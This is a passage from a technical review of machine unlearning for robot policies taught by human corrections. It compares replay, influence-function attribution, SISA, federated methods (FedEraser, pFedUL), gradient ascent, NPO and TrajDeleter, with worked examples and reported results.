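| Remove each session by replay | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Use the stored weight changes | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Count corrections | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Removing each user by replay took about 18,000 training steps, while counting took none, but the difference between the two methods' results was not statistically significant for either kind of correction. Replay correctly named the single most influential user in 45 to 50% of cases, compared with 17% for counting, which is the same as guessing among six people. When there were only three users and one was clearly harmful, replay identified that user in 85 to 95% of runs.

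Replay's accuracy also depended on the behaviour. Its correlation with users' "true" influence was 0.56 for the choice of gap but only 0.08 to 0.11 for speed. The test itself may explain some of this weakness, because it took each user's true influence from a single rerun, which contained unmeasured training noise. An operator could reasonably use replay to look for one person who has taught the robot something harmful, but it would be hard to justify using it to rank several ordinary users or to blame one of them.

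### Influence functions and CUPID

Influence functions estimate what would happen without a recording, but they avoid retraining. Let f be the quantity of interest, ℓ(z) the loss on training example z, and n the number of examples. The estimated change in f from leaving out z is

(1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) describes how the loss on z changes with the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the data, and multiplying by its inverse makes the change in weights smaller in directions where that loss curves more sharply. The gradient ∇f then converts the change in weights into a change in f.

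Suppose a policy consists of one number, its speed, and learns by minimising half the squared error on four recordings: 0.3 from A and three of 0.8 from B. The learned speed is their average, 0.675. Here H = 1, ∇f = 1 and ∇ℓ for A's recording is 0.675 − 0.3 = 0.375. The formula predicts that removing A's recording will raise the speed by 0.375 / 4 = 0.094. The true increase is 0.125. The prediction is too low because the formula assumes a very small change, and A's recording is a quarter of the data.

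*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to robots. It estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's success rate, which depends on a long series of actions. The trained policy attempts the task several times, and each attempt scores +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in an attempt, the method estimates how much each demonstration increased the policy's probability of choosing it. It then multiplies these estimates by the attempt's score and averages over the attempts. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed attempts gets a low value, and the engineer can leave it out of the next training run.

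The researchers tested CUPID on a Franka arm, with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task and 25 attempts for the estimates. In one task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest lifted it into place. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. New policies trained on the data CUPID selected succeeded in 84 to 88% of attempts. In another task, pulling a book from a shelf, success rose from 44% to 84%. Each success rate comes from only 25 attempts.

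An engineer could adapt the method to habits by scoring each attempt +1 if the robot goes behind the sofa and −1 if it does not, then adding up the totals for each person's demonstrations. Agia and colleagues did not test this. Their method also does not account for interactions between demonstrations, which would matter when removing everything one person recorded. If A and C both taught the robot to use the low cupboard, leaving out one person's demonstrations might change little, even though leaving out both people's would end the habit. The method also cannot detect that B gave a correction only because A had taught the robot something first.

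The calculation takes about as much computation as training the policy, and the estimates are noisy when there are few attempts. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 attempts on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. For large models, *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used approximations to reduce the computation from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26 for a VLA trained on 50 simulated tasks. The model succeeded in 30.3% of attempts when trained on half the demonstrations, chosen by these estimates, compared with 29.4% when trained on all of them. This makes it practical to search a large policy's training data for harmful demonstrations, but an operator can identify who gave them only by recording each person's name when the demonstrations are collected.

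## Retraining without the person

The most direct way to remove A's influence is to retrain the policy without A's recordings. For a household robot, this usually means restoring the factory weights and repeating only the personal training, because A had no part in the factory's demonstrations. If the manufacturer also used A's recordings to train its base policy, it has to retrain that too, which costs far more.

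### Exact retraining and SISA

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Under the strict definition in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019), removing A's data is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training that never used the data. Retraining without A's data meets this definition automatically. The paper adds that comparing weights proves little, because two models can have different weights after training on the same data, or the same weights after training on different data. An operator can therefore demonstrate exact removal only by showing how the training was done.

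SISA (short for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated") reduces the computation needed for retraining. The operator divides the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. If A's data are all in one of 20 shards, the operator retrains one model instead of 20.

Within a shard, the software trains on the first slice of data, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, saving a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) before it adds each slice. With four equal slices, the steps take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of work, 10 in total. If A's data are in the third slice, the operator restarts from the checkpoint saved before that slice and redoes the last two steps, which take 3 + 4 = 7 units. The average over all four slices is 7.5 units, a quarter less than starting from scratch. More slices help only a little, since the average reduction for one request never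 exceeds a third.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classifiers, with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It removed records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping histories and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. The share of photographs for which the correct label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19 percentage points, because each model had seen too few examples of each category. In a test with ten shards, starting from a model already trained on other photographs reduced this kind of loss to less than one percentage point. SISA is no faster than full retraining when there are more than about three removal requests per shard.

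A robot that starts from a good base policy resembles the favourable case with ten shards, but voting works better for labels than for movements, because the average of two people's movements may suit neither. A robot with one shard per person would have to choose one model at a time, much like a robot with separately trained adapters. Slices suit a robot better than shards, because people teach it in sessions and the software can save a checkpoint before each session.

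### Replaying the sessions in order

Pathak and Krishna apply the idea of restarting from a checkpoint to their simulated robots and call the method replay. It needs a log with an entry for each session.

| What the log stores | What replay needs it for |
|---|---|
| Who taught the session, and when | Finding A's sessions and keeping the others in order |
| The corrections | Training data |
| The robot's own action at each correction | Separating a nudge from the robot's movement |
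| The random seed and number of training steps | Repeating the same update |
| A checkpoint from before the update | A place to restart; the base policy also works, but takes longer |

To remove A, the operator then does the following:

1. Load the checkpoint saved just before A's first session.
2. Go to the next session that someone else taught. Train on its corrections with the original seed, number of steps and mix of data, using a replay buffer that contains only other people's earlier sessions.
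3. Do the same for every later session in its original order, skipping all of A's.
4. Install the resulting policy on the robot.
5. Delete the old log and every checkpoint saved after A's first session began.

The amount of retraining depends on when the person being removed taught the robot. Suppose A, B and C take turns for four sessions each, with 200 training steps per session. A goes first, so removing A means returning to the base policy and repeating the other eight sessions, or 1,600 of the original 2,400 steps. If each person instead finishes all four sessions before the next begins, removing C, who goes last, requires no retraining because the operator can restore the checkpoint from before C's first session.

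The final deletion matters because anyone with the old log or the later checkpoints could bring A's habits back. The log contains A's corrections, and the checkpoints contain what the robot learned from them. The operator would still need a log to replay again if C later withdrew, and can write a new one during the replay, with new checkpoints and only the remaining users' corrections. If those users took over from the robot, the operator can leave the old robot's actions out of the new log. If they nudged it, their corrections also contain A's influence, a problem described below.

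A large model needs a more detailed log. Abdullah X (2025) built one for language models in *Unlearning at Scale*. The log records the examples in each small batch, their order, the random seed, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the training step. When the software replays the log, it replaces each deleted example with a blank that has no weight. The replay doesn't require the deleted text, so the operator can erase it beforehand.

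In the largest test, the request covered a random 5% of the data used to continue training a model with 2.8 billion weights. The replay exactly matched a separate run without those examples, both in every weight and in the state of the optimiser. The optimiser is the part of the training software that keeps running averages of past adjustments. A robot's checkpoint should include its state too, because two policies with identical weights can learn differently from the same correction if their optimiser states differ. The state also carries traces of A's training, so the operator has to delete the old copies.

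Such an exact match requires the same software and hardware settings, and a robot's maker may change both over several years. The log must also exist from the start, since nobody can reconstruct the order and seeds afterwards. Abdullah X also found that the weights differed if the gaps left by deleted examples were closed, because this moved the remaining examples into different batches. An operator who promises "the policy trained without A" therefore has to say what happens to the places A's examples held in the batches.

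Replay saves little training when the examples to be removed are scattered. Suppose A's 40 demonstrations are at random positions in one pass through a manufacturer's training data. On average, the first will appear after about 1/41 of the pass, so the manufacturer has to repeat nearly 98% of it. Replay can save much more on A's own robot, where the demonstrations belong to particular sessions.

### What one-pass retraining loses

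Retraining after deleting A's data usually means mixing the remaining corrections and training on them in one pass. Pathak and Krishna compared this with replay. They gave both methods the same corrections and measured how far each result was from the rerun reference.

The researchers needed a different noise floor to judge replay fairly. The ordinary floor comes from repeating the reference's whole history with new random seeds. But replay exactly copies the sessions before the first one with A, the removed user, so chance cannot make those sessions differ. The researchers therefore changed the seeds only from A's first session onwards and measured how far those runs ended from the reference. They call the average distance the prefix floor.

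When users corrected the robot by taking over, replay ended 0.91 prefix floors from the reference on Delivery2D and 0.90 on Arm3, about the distance expected from chance alone. One-pass retraining on Delivery2D ended 1.30 ordinary noise floors away. After replay, the robot's match to the removed user's preferences was only 0.001 higher than the reference's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Influence between users explains little of this error. In the frozen-robot control, where every user corrects the original base policy, one-pass retraining on Delivery2D still ended 1.30 floors from the reference.

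The main cause is the loss of the order in which people taught the robot. Suppose the household robot starts at 0.5 metres per second and each session moves it halfway to the speed its teacher wants. B wants 0.8 and C wants 0.4. If B teaches first, the speed goes from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to 0.525. If C teaches first, it goes to 0.45 and then to 0.625. Mixing the corrections gives an average target of 0.6, and two half-steps towards it bring the speed to 0.575, which matches neither order.

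To test this directly, Pathak and Krishna replayed the sessions in a random order. The policy ended 0.44 floors farther from the reference, and 1.28 floors farther in the frozen-robot control. They also tried to improve one-pass retraining without restoring the order. Matching the original mix of data in each batch did not help, and neither did giving each session the same effective weight as in the original training. Early sessions had counted for more in total because the replay buffer kept reusing them. In one example, the first session accounted for 19% of all the training and the last for 9%. The last sessions still shaped the final robot most, because no later training changed what it had learned from them.

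One-pass retraining therefore favours whoever usually went first. When the order in each round was A, B, C, the preference match for A was 0.25 too high. When the researchers reversed the order, A's advantage disappeared and C's match was 0.19 too high. With B removed, the match for B was 0.20 too low in one order and 0.23 too high in the other. So an operator who finds few of B's habits in a retrained robot may be seeing the effect of the order rather than a successful removal.

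Research on language models also suggests that the order of training affects unlearning. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained copies of Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning method to each copy. The methods they tested push a model away from the forget set without using any other data. After unlearning, the drop in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. The models were usually slowest to forget the data they had learned last.

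Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. Two models trained on the same data in different orders end up with slightly different weights, and each unlearning step multiplies part of that difference by a number greater than 1. If a weight differs by 0.02 and each step multiplies the difference by 1.1, the difference is about 0.13 after 20 steps. The two models therefore cannot both match the same retrained reference. The result does not cover methods that also use the retained data or prepare for removal during training, so it does not apply to replay, which does both.

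In the robot simulations, the advantage of replay is consistent but small compared with training noise, and the simulations used scripted users and tiny networks. On a real robot, the operator could check that the software had repeated every session correctly, but would have no reference rerun to compare the result with.

### Why nudges defeat replay

Replay trains on other people's corrections exactly as logged. If B only nudged the robot, B's logged corrections still carry some of A's influence.

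Suppose the robot would move at 0.03 in some situation after A's teaching, and at 0.01 if A had never taught it. These are velocities per step, as in Delivery2D. B wants it to stand still, so B's preferred action is 0, and B nudges with α = 0.3. The log records

0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.021

Without A, the same kind of nudge would have produced

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.007

Replaying the training without A's sessions leaves the recorded value of 0.021 unchanged, so the robot learns from B to move three times as fast as it should.

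The operator could try to rebuild the correction. The log also contains the robot's own action, 0.03, so B's nudge changed it by 0.021 − 0.03 = −0.009. Adding this change to what the replayed robot would do gives 0.01 − 0.009 = 0.001. This is wrong too, because B pushed hard against a robot that was far from what B wanted, and would have pushed a slower robot less. In general, the error in the rebuilt correction is

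α × (replayed robot's action − old robot's action)

which here is 0.3 × (0.01 − 0.03) = −0.006. Stronger nudges make the error larger. In the simulation, replay with rebuilt corrections did worse than plain replay at every strength Pathak and Krishna tried.

At α = 0.3, plain replay ended 1.50 prefix floors from the reference on Delivery2D and 1.69 on Arm3. On Delivery2D it fell short at every strength tested from 0.2 to 0.6, and up to 0.45 it also kept too much of the removed user's habits. The excess in preference match was 0.024 to 0.058, so the robot usually did not visibly go back to the old habit. One-pass retraining was no better, and at strengths up to 0.6 it left the robot about as far from the reference as doing nothing, or farther.

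Replay worked as well as chance allowed when α was 0.1 or at least 0.8. At 0.8 or more, the recorded action is mostly the user's own. At 0.1 it is mostly the robot's, but the removed user had also nudged the robot at that strength and had probably changed it very little.

An operator could avoid the rebuilding error by recording what B wanted. If the log contains α and the robot's action, the formula for a nudge gives B's preferred action:

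(0.021 − 0.7 × 0.03) / 0.3 = 0

The operator can then calculate the correct 0.007. Pathak and Krishna assume that a real operator does not know each user's preferred action. But a system such as BlenDAgger, which reads the person's input and sets the mixture itself, could store both the input and the mixture. The input may not match what the person wants, since people may push harder than they mean to.

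The researchers tested the best case for replay by giving it the preferred actions directly from the users' programs. At strengths up to 0.3, this removed 43 to 64% of the error in preference match. However, the average distance from the reference barely changed, ranging from 13% closer to 8% farther.

The labels were now right, but they still covered only the situations the old robot had got into. Better labels can improve B's corrections from behind the sofa, but they cannot add corrections for a route the robot never took.

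Takeovers are much easier to remove than nudges, but tests of BlenDAgger on a real robot arm suggest that nudges can produce a more reliable robot. A manufacturer that expects people to withdraw could have users take over when they teach personal preferences and use nudges only for general skills, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Letting other users overwrite the habit

An operator without a log may hope that new corrections will overwrite the old habits. Pathak and Krishna tested this on Delivery2D with the harmful user H. After H left, the remaining users, who all preferred the opposite gap, kept correcting the robot by taking over. The researchers repeated the experiment with H's corrections deleted from the replay buffer and changed nothing else.

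The table shows the robot's share of trips through H's gap minus the rerun reference's share. Zero means none of the habit is left.

| Further rounds without H | H's corrections kept | H's corrections deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.66 | +0.66 |
| 2 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| 4 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| 8 | +0.10 | +0.01 |

With H's corrections in the buffer, most of the habit disappeared in two rounds, but about 15% remained after eight. The buffer's effect fades slowly. If H and two other users had each taught four sessions before H left, H's sessions would be four of the first 12 and still four of the 27 in the buffer by the end of the eighth further round. They would make up almost 4% of each training batch if every session had the same number of corrections. Deleting H's corrections before the next person starts teaching takes little effort, and in this test it ended the habit within two rounds.

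H's other habit, putting the object down outside the goal, disappeared without any deletion. On Delivery2D it returned to the reference's level within eight rounds. On Arm3 it fell to 7% of episodes after two rounds, below the reference's 15%. The researchers credit the remaining users, who corrected the mistake every time. But those users also opposed H's gap, and the buffer presumably held H's corrections for both habits, so this explanation doesn't fully account for why the route lasted longer.

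The result also varied with the users. When at most half of the remaining users opposed H's gap, the habit faded to the reference robot's level with or without the deletion. One likely reason is that the reference robot then also uses H's gap fairly often, so there is less of a difference to remove. When users noticed only 40% of the trips or drops they disliked, slightly more of the habit seemed to remain after four rounds, but with ten seeds this could have been chance. When users nudged at α = 0.3 and noticed everything, the habit was weaker from the start and gone within two rounds.

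Continued correction can therefore satisfy B, but B only corrects the behaviour B sees. If A taught the robot what to do during a power cut, that behaviour can stay in the weights until the next power cut. An operator who wants to remove everything the robot learned from A needs to restart training from a policy that A did not influence.

### Removing one household from a shared model

Replay needs everyone's corrections in one place. A manufacturer with robots in many homes may never collect them, because it can use federated learning instead. Each robot trains a copy of the shared model on its own recordings and sends back only the change in the weights. The manufacturer's server averages these changes, counting those from robots with more data more heavily, and sends out the new model for the next round.

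If A withdraws, the recordings are easy to delete because they are on A's robot. But the shared model already includes the changes that A's robot sent, and every robot's later changes started from that model.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced FedEraser in *Federated Unlearning* and describe it as the first method for removing one participant, or client, from a federated model. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) still calls it the classical approach. During normal training, the server stores the clients' changes to the model at regular intervals, such as every second round. To remove a client, the server goes back to the initial model and rebuilds the later models from the other clients' stored changes.

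Those changes need adjusting, because B's robot calculated them from a model that A had influenced. At each stored round, B's robot trains briefly from the rebuilt model and returns a new change. The server keeps the length of the old change but uses the direction of the new one:

adjusted change = length of stored change × direction of new change

Suppose a model has two weights and B's stored change was (3, 4), which has length 5. The brief new training gives (0.6, 0). The adjusted change is (5, 0), which has the length of the stored change and the direction of the new one. The server averages the adjusted changes from all the remaining clients, updates the model and goes on to the next stored round.

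FedEraser should be four times as fast as full retraining if it stores every second round and does half the usual local training. In tests with 20 clients on census records, shopping histories, handwritten digits and small photographs, it was 3.4 to 4.8 times as fast. Its accuracy on new data was close to a retrained model's. Adding up the stored changes without adjusting them was almost instant, but reached only 40.8% accuracy on the photographs, compared with FedEraser's 56.2%.

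Storing fewer rounds saves more time but may leave more of A's influence in the model. With every tenth round stored, FedEraser was about 12 times as fast, and the rebuilt models became more accurate on the removed client's data. The researchers suggest that some of that client's influence may have remained. On the shopping data, though, accuracy on other people's records rose by about as much, so the models may simply have been better overall.

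FedEraser accounts for the way each change depends on earlier ones, but it assumes that the clients' data are independent, so B's robot retrains on the same local recordings as before. That is reasonable for photographs, which would be the same if A had never joined. Pathak and Krishna point out that robot corrections break the assumption, because people correct whatever the current policy does. *When Unlearning Fails* (2026) describes the same problem in a federated network where each client runs the shared policy, keeps the attempts that pass a check and adds them to its own training data. If A's robot changes the shared policy, it also changes what the other robots record, and erasing A's recordings does not undo this.

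Many federated systems also divide the model into shared layers and personal layers that stay with each client. For robots, the shared layers might interpret camera images while an adapter in each home holds that household's preferences. *pFedUL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to remove one client from such a system. Deleting A's personal layers is simple, but changing the shared layers is harder because the other clients' personal layers were trained to work with them.

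pFedUL has three stages. During normal training, the server keeps a running average of the squared changes that each client's data call for in each shared layer. When A leaves, it works out A's share of the total for each layer:

A's share = A's average / sum of all clients' averages

If 20 clients had equal influence, each would have a 5% share. If A's share of one layer is 12%, the method treats A's influence on that layer as unusually strong.

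In the second stage, the server edits only the layers where A's share is well above the layer average. In those layers, it changes the weights that were most sensitive to A's data and had moved farthest from their starting values, and it limits the size of each change. The edit moves these weights still farther from their starting values, which the paper justifies with a rule of thumb, not a proof. In the third stage, the other clients retrain their personal layers for one or two passes through their own data, with the shared layers fixed.

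The tests removed one of 20 clients from image classifiers. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for one of the four kinds of personalised model tested. The membership test predicts whether a photograph was in the removed client's training data, and 50% is no better than guessing. The next two columns show the model's accuracy for the other clients after the removal and the average share of their earlier accuracy that they kept.

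| Method | Membership test | Accuracy for other clients | Share of accuracy kept | Speed compared with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 79.1% | 85.3% | – | – |
| FedEraser on the shared layers | 54.1% | 79.5% | 86.9% | 3.4 times |
| Pushing every shared layer away from the client's data | 49.8% | 73.1% | 83.3% | 9.9 times |
| The same, then retraining on the other clients' data | 59.1% | 83.0% | 94.6% | 6.3 times |
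| pFedUL | 51.1% | 84.2% | 97.5% | 8.4 times |
| Full retraining | 50.2% | 84.9% | Set at 100% | 1 |

Across all three datasets and four kinds of model, pFedUL scored 0.8 to 2.5 points higher than full retraining on the membership test, and its accuracy for the remaining clients was 0.4 to 0.8 points lower. On CIFAR-10 it edited six of the 17 shared layers, and the choice of layers mattered. Editing the six where the client had the smallest share instead left the membership score at 68.7%.

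Part of pFedUL's advantage comes from the last stage, which the researchers did not add to the competing methods. Without that stage, the other clients kept 94.8% of their accuracy, almost the same as the 94.6% they kept with the method that retrains on their data after the push. pFedUL still removed far more evidence of the departed client than that method did.

A harder test removed a client that held more than 80% of the examples of two rare categories, similar to a household with the only sliding cupboard door in the manufacturer's data. The other clients kept 95.1% of their accuracy. A model retrained without the removed client might also have become worse at the rare categories, but the measure cannot show this because the researchers set the retrained model's score at 100% by definition. The test therefore does not establish how much accuracy the other clients should have kept.

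*Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (2025) tested existing methods on more realistic differences between clients' data and found that they had trouble both forgetting and treating the remaining clients fairly. pFedUL was not part of the robot simulations, and its own tests used only image classifiers with fixed data. A manufacturer that adopted it would also have to delete the running averages for A after the removal, because they can reveal what kind of data A's robot had collected.

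## Training the policy to forget chosen data

An operator who lacks the records or computing time for retraining can instead train the current policy a little further, using A's recordings as examples of what it should no longer do. This is much quicker than retraining, but the result only approximates a policy that never learned from A. The operator also has to keep A's recordings until this training is finished.

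### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that the recorded actions become less likely, usually while ordinary training continues on the retain set:

loss = retain loss − λ × forget loss

Each of the two losses is the average of −log π(a | h, g) over its set, and λ sets the strength of forgetting. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes a common variant that replaces the retain loss with a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs on the retained data.

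The policy learned A's habits by reducing its error on A's recordings, so increasing that error should undo the learning. In the earlier example, training raised the cupboard's probability from 0.5 to 0.99. A policy that had never learned from A would give it 0.5, so a perfect edit would return the probability to 0.5 and no lower.

Gradient ascent does not stop by itself when the probability reaches 0.5. Suppose the policy computes a score u for the cupboard and turns it into the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The derivative of log p with respect to u is 1 − p, which determines how hard each training step pushes the score down. The push is 0.01 at p = 0.99, 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. The edit therefore starts slowly, is still speeding up when it passes the correct value of 0.5, and then continues at almost full strength for as long as training runs. The error, −log p, has no upper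 limit, so it can always grow further. In a real network, the score depends on weights that the robot also uses to grip and steer, so the push damages those skills too. The retain loss protects them only in situations that the retained recordings cover.

The problem is worse for a policy that outputs a number and trains on squared error. Suppose A taught the robot to move at 0.3 metres per second, and the policy has learned 0.31. Each ascent step moves the speed further from 0.3, by an amount that depends only on its current distance from 0.3 and not on the factory speed of 0.5. If each step adds 10% to the distance, 50 steps multiply it by about 117, and the speed becomes 0.3 + 1.17 = 1.47. If the policy had learned 0.29, the same steps would give −0.87, and the robot would drive backwards.

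Language models break down in a similar way. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient ascent briefly brought a model closer to one retrained without the forget set. The model then rapidly got worse at everything and produced gibberish. In one test, it came closest to the retrained model at the sixth training step. An engineer could stop early, but the researchers found no pattern in when the best step came. They needed a retrained model to identify it, and operators use unlearning to avoid retraining.

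Pathak and Krishna tried gradient ascent on their simulated robots. They trained the deployed policy for 200 steps to fit the removed user's corrections worse while still fitting everyone else's, bounding the loss to keep it finite. On Arm3 with takeover corrections, the policy ended 10 noise floors from the rerun reference, and task success fell from 0.76 to 0.54. An earlier run on Delivery2D ended 23 noise floors away. The unedited robots in their experiments were at most 1.75 noise floors from the reference, so the edit on Arm3 left the robot more than five times as far away as leaving it unedited would have.

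Pathak and Krishna attribute the damage to the objective, which does not specify how much of the user's behaviour to remove. They report results for only one length of training, so a shorter run might have done less harm. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that longer runs of ascent also moved a real robot arm's policy away from a retrained one.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, weakens the push as the policy forgets. They adapted it from a way of training language models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected half and treats every example in the forget set as a rejected answer. Its loss is

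loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + rᵝ)

where r is the new probability of the recorded action divided by its probability before the edit, and β is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example has the weight

weight = 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

With β = 1, the NPO weight is 2r/(1 + r). The table shows this weight for the low cupboard, which had a probability of 0.99 before the edit. The last column is the push of gradient ascent multiplied by the NPO weight.

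| Cupboard's new probability | r | Push of gradient ascent | NPO weight | Push of NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Once the cupboard's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, NPO hardly pushes it any lower. A larger β makes the push weaken sooner, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

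Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier with nearly unrelated examples, gradient ascent moves the model a distance proportional to the number of steps. With NPO, the distance grows only as the logarithm of that number, so in a long run, taking ten times as many steps adds a roughly fixed amount to it.

NPO still overshoots. When the probability has fallen to 0.5, where it would be for a policy never trained on A's data, NPO keeps pushing it down at about a third of full strength, and its loss is lowest when the probability is zero. NPO gives the engineer more time to stop than gradient ascent does and causes less damage along the way, but it provides no more information about where to stop.

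The main tests used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights on all the authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. They counted the forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test found no significant difference between the edited model and a retrained one at the usual 5% level. When the forget set contained 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with a retain loss both met this standard and kept most of the model's other abilities. The standard is fairly lenient, because a test can miss a real difference.

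Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and the model's general abilities, but a weight of 5 made forgetting worse again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves ordinary sentence patterns, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, as a retrained model would. If the household robot forgot in the same way, it would still carry a plate properly but no longer favour A's cupboard.

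NPO is now a standard baseline, and *Replay What Matters* (2026) lists it among its own, together with gradient ascent. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO does not require anyone to specify what the model should answer instead. This is convenient if the operator has only A's recordings, but it means that NPO does not determine where the robot will put the plates. When the cupboard becomes less likely, the probability moves to the policy's other possible actions, which could be putting them on the shelf or the floor.

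### Policies that output continuous actions

NPO needs the probability of each recorded action before and after the edit. OpenVLA produces movements as tokens, so an engineer can read their probabilities as in a language model. Diffusion policies don't give these probabilities directly, and neither do the related flow-matching policies, such as π0 and π0.5. A flow-matching policy turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps that the network predicts.

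To train it, the software mixes a recorded action a with noise ε:

aₜ = (1 − t)ε + ta

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action). The network sees the mixture and predicts the direction from the noise to the action, a − ε. Its squared error on this prediction is low when the policy readily produces actions like the recorded one. *FlowPRO* (2026) uses this error in place of −log probability. With the same substitution in NPO,

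log r ≈ old error − new error

If the error on one of A's actions rises from 0.2 to 4.8, r is about e⁻⁴·⁶ = 0.01 and the weight is again about 0.02. The same substitution would prevent the runaway speed in the earlier example, because the weight shrinks faster than the error grows. But unlike a probability, a squared error has no fixed scale, so the engineer has to choose β by experiment.

The substitution is also less reliable for forgetting than for learning. According to *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025), flow-matching training optimises a lower bound on the likelihood of the recorded actions. Reducing the error raises this bound, which guarantees a higher minimum likelihood. Increasing the error lowers the bound, but the likelihood itself may stay well above it. A large error on A's recordings therefore does not show that the robot has become equally unlikely to act as A did. Both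 of these papers use the error to improve policies, and neither is about unlearning.

### TrajDeleter

Some robots learn from rewards rather than by imitation. In offline reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without trying anything out during training. Each trajectory is a sequence of situations, actions and rewards. *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, proposes a way to remove the influence of chosen trajectories from a policy trained this way.

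The method uses the value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward if the robot takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. Many offline methods train a value function alongside the policy to identify which actions are worth repeating.

In the forgetting phase, training tries to make this quantity large:

average Q on the remaining trajectories − λ × average Q on the forget trajectories

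Each update makes actions of above-average value more likely in situations from the remaining trajectories and less likely in situations from the forget trajectories. The software then re-estimates the value function for the changed policy and repeats the process. In the convergence phase, it trains only on the remaining trajectories. It brings the new value function close to the original one on those trajectories and uses the new function to steady the policy.

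Gong and colleagues treat a drop in performance as a sign of forgetting, because an agent should do worse in situations it has forgotten. This can conflict with their stated aim of matching an agent trained without the data. Suppose the household robot earns a reward for each plate it puts away unbroken. In the situations A recorded, the forgetting phase would favour actions that earn less, such as dropping the plate. A robot trained without A's recordings would have learned from other people's recordings to hold on to the plate.

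The tests used the one-legged Hopper, Half-Cheetah and the two-legged Walker2D, three simulated robots that run forward as fast as they can. The researchers trained agents with six offline learning methods and removed 1% or 5% of the trajectories. They compared TrajDeleter with full retraining and two simpler edits: fine-tuning on the remaining data, and fine-tuning after giving random rewards to the trajectories to be forgotten.

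Gong and colleagues report that TrajDeleter "unlearned" 92.7%, 99.5% and 90.5% of the chosen trajectories on the three tasks, as measured by their own test, TrajAuditor. The test fine-tunes five copies of the original agent on all the data and records the values they predict along each trajectory. It counts a trajectory as forgotten if the edited agent's values fall outside the copies' usual range. The table shows the average share of chosen trajectories that TrajAuditor still classed as training data.

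| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 73.8% | 49.2% | 60.1% |
| Random rewards | 51.6% | 27.7% | 33.2% |
| TrajDeleter | 7.4% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Full retraining | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.9% |

After TrajDeleter's edit, at most 3.5% of the trajectories to be forgotten still counted as training data in 32 of the 36 combinations of task, learning method and amount removed. The other four all used the learning method PLAS-P, on the Hopper and Walker2D tasks, and the share there was 40 to 61%. On average, the edited agents' total rewards were within about 2% of the retrained agents'. An edit took about three minutes, while retraining took more than three hours.

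In this comparison, a short period of fine-tuning on other people's data removed only some of the traces of A. The low percentages for TrajDeleter are harder to interpret. TrajAuditor missed about a fifth of the trajectories that were in the training data, so a trajectory it doesn't detect may still have left traces. It also checks for changes in the value function, which TrajDeleter's training alters directly. An agent changed well beyond the point of matching the retrained reference would therefore pass this test too.

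The convergence phase mainly repairs performance. Leaving it out when removing 5% of the data lowered the average total reward on Hopper by 1,272 (a retrained agent earns roughly 3,400), but did not change the share of trajectories that TrajAuditor detected.

Another experiment resembles the removal of a harmful user. The researchers corrupted the recorded actions in up to 5% of the data, which reduced the average reward on Hopper from 3,357 to 2,114. After TrajDeleter removed the corrupted trajectories, the average reward returned to 3,360. This is good evidence that the method can undo damage to task performance when the operator knows exactly which trajectories caused it.

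As Li, Zhang and colleagues note, TrajDeleter does not work on a robot that learns purely by imitation, because such a robot has no rewards and no value function. It could suit a household robot whose owner rates each attempt, provided the manufacturer keeps the ratings and the value function.

### VLA-Forget

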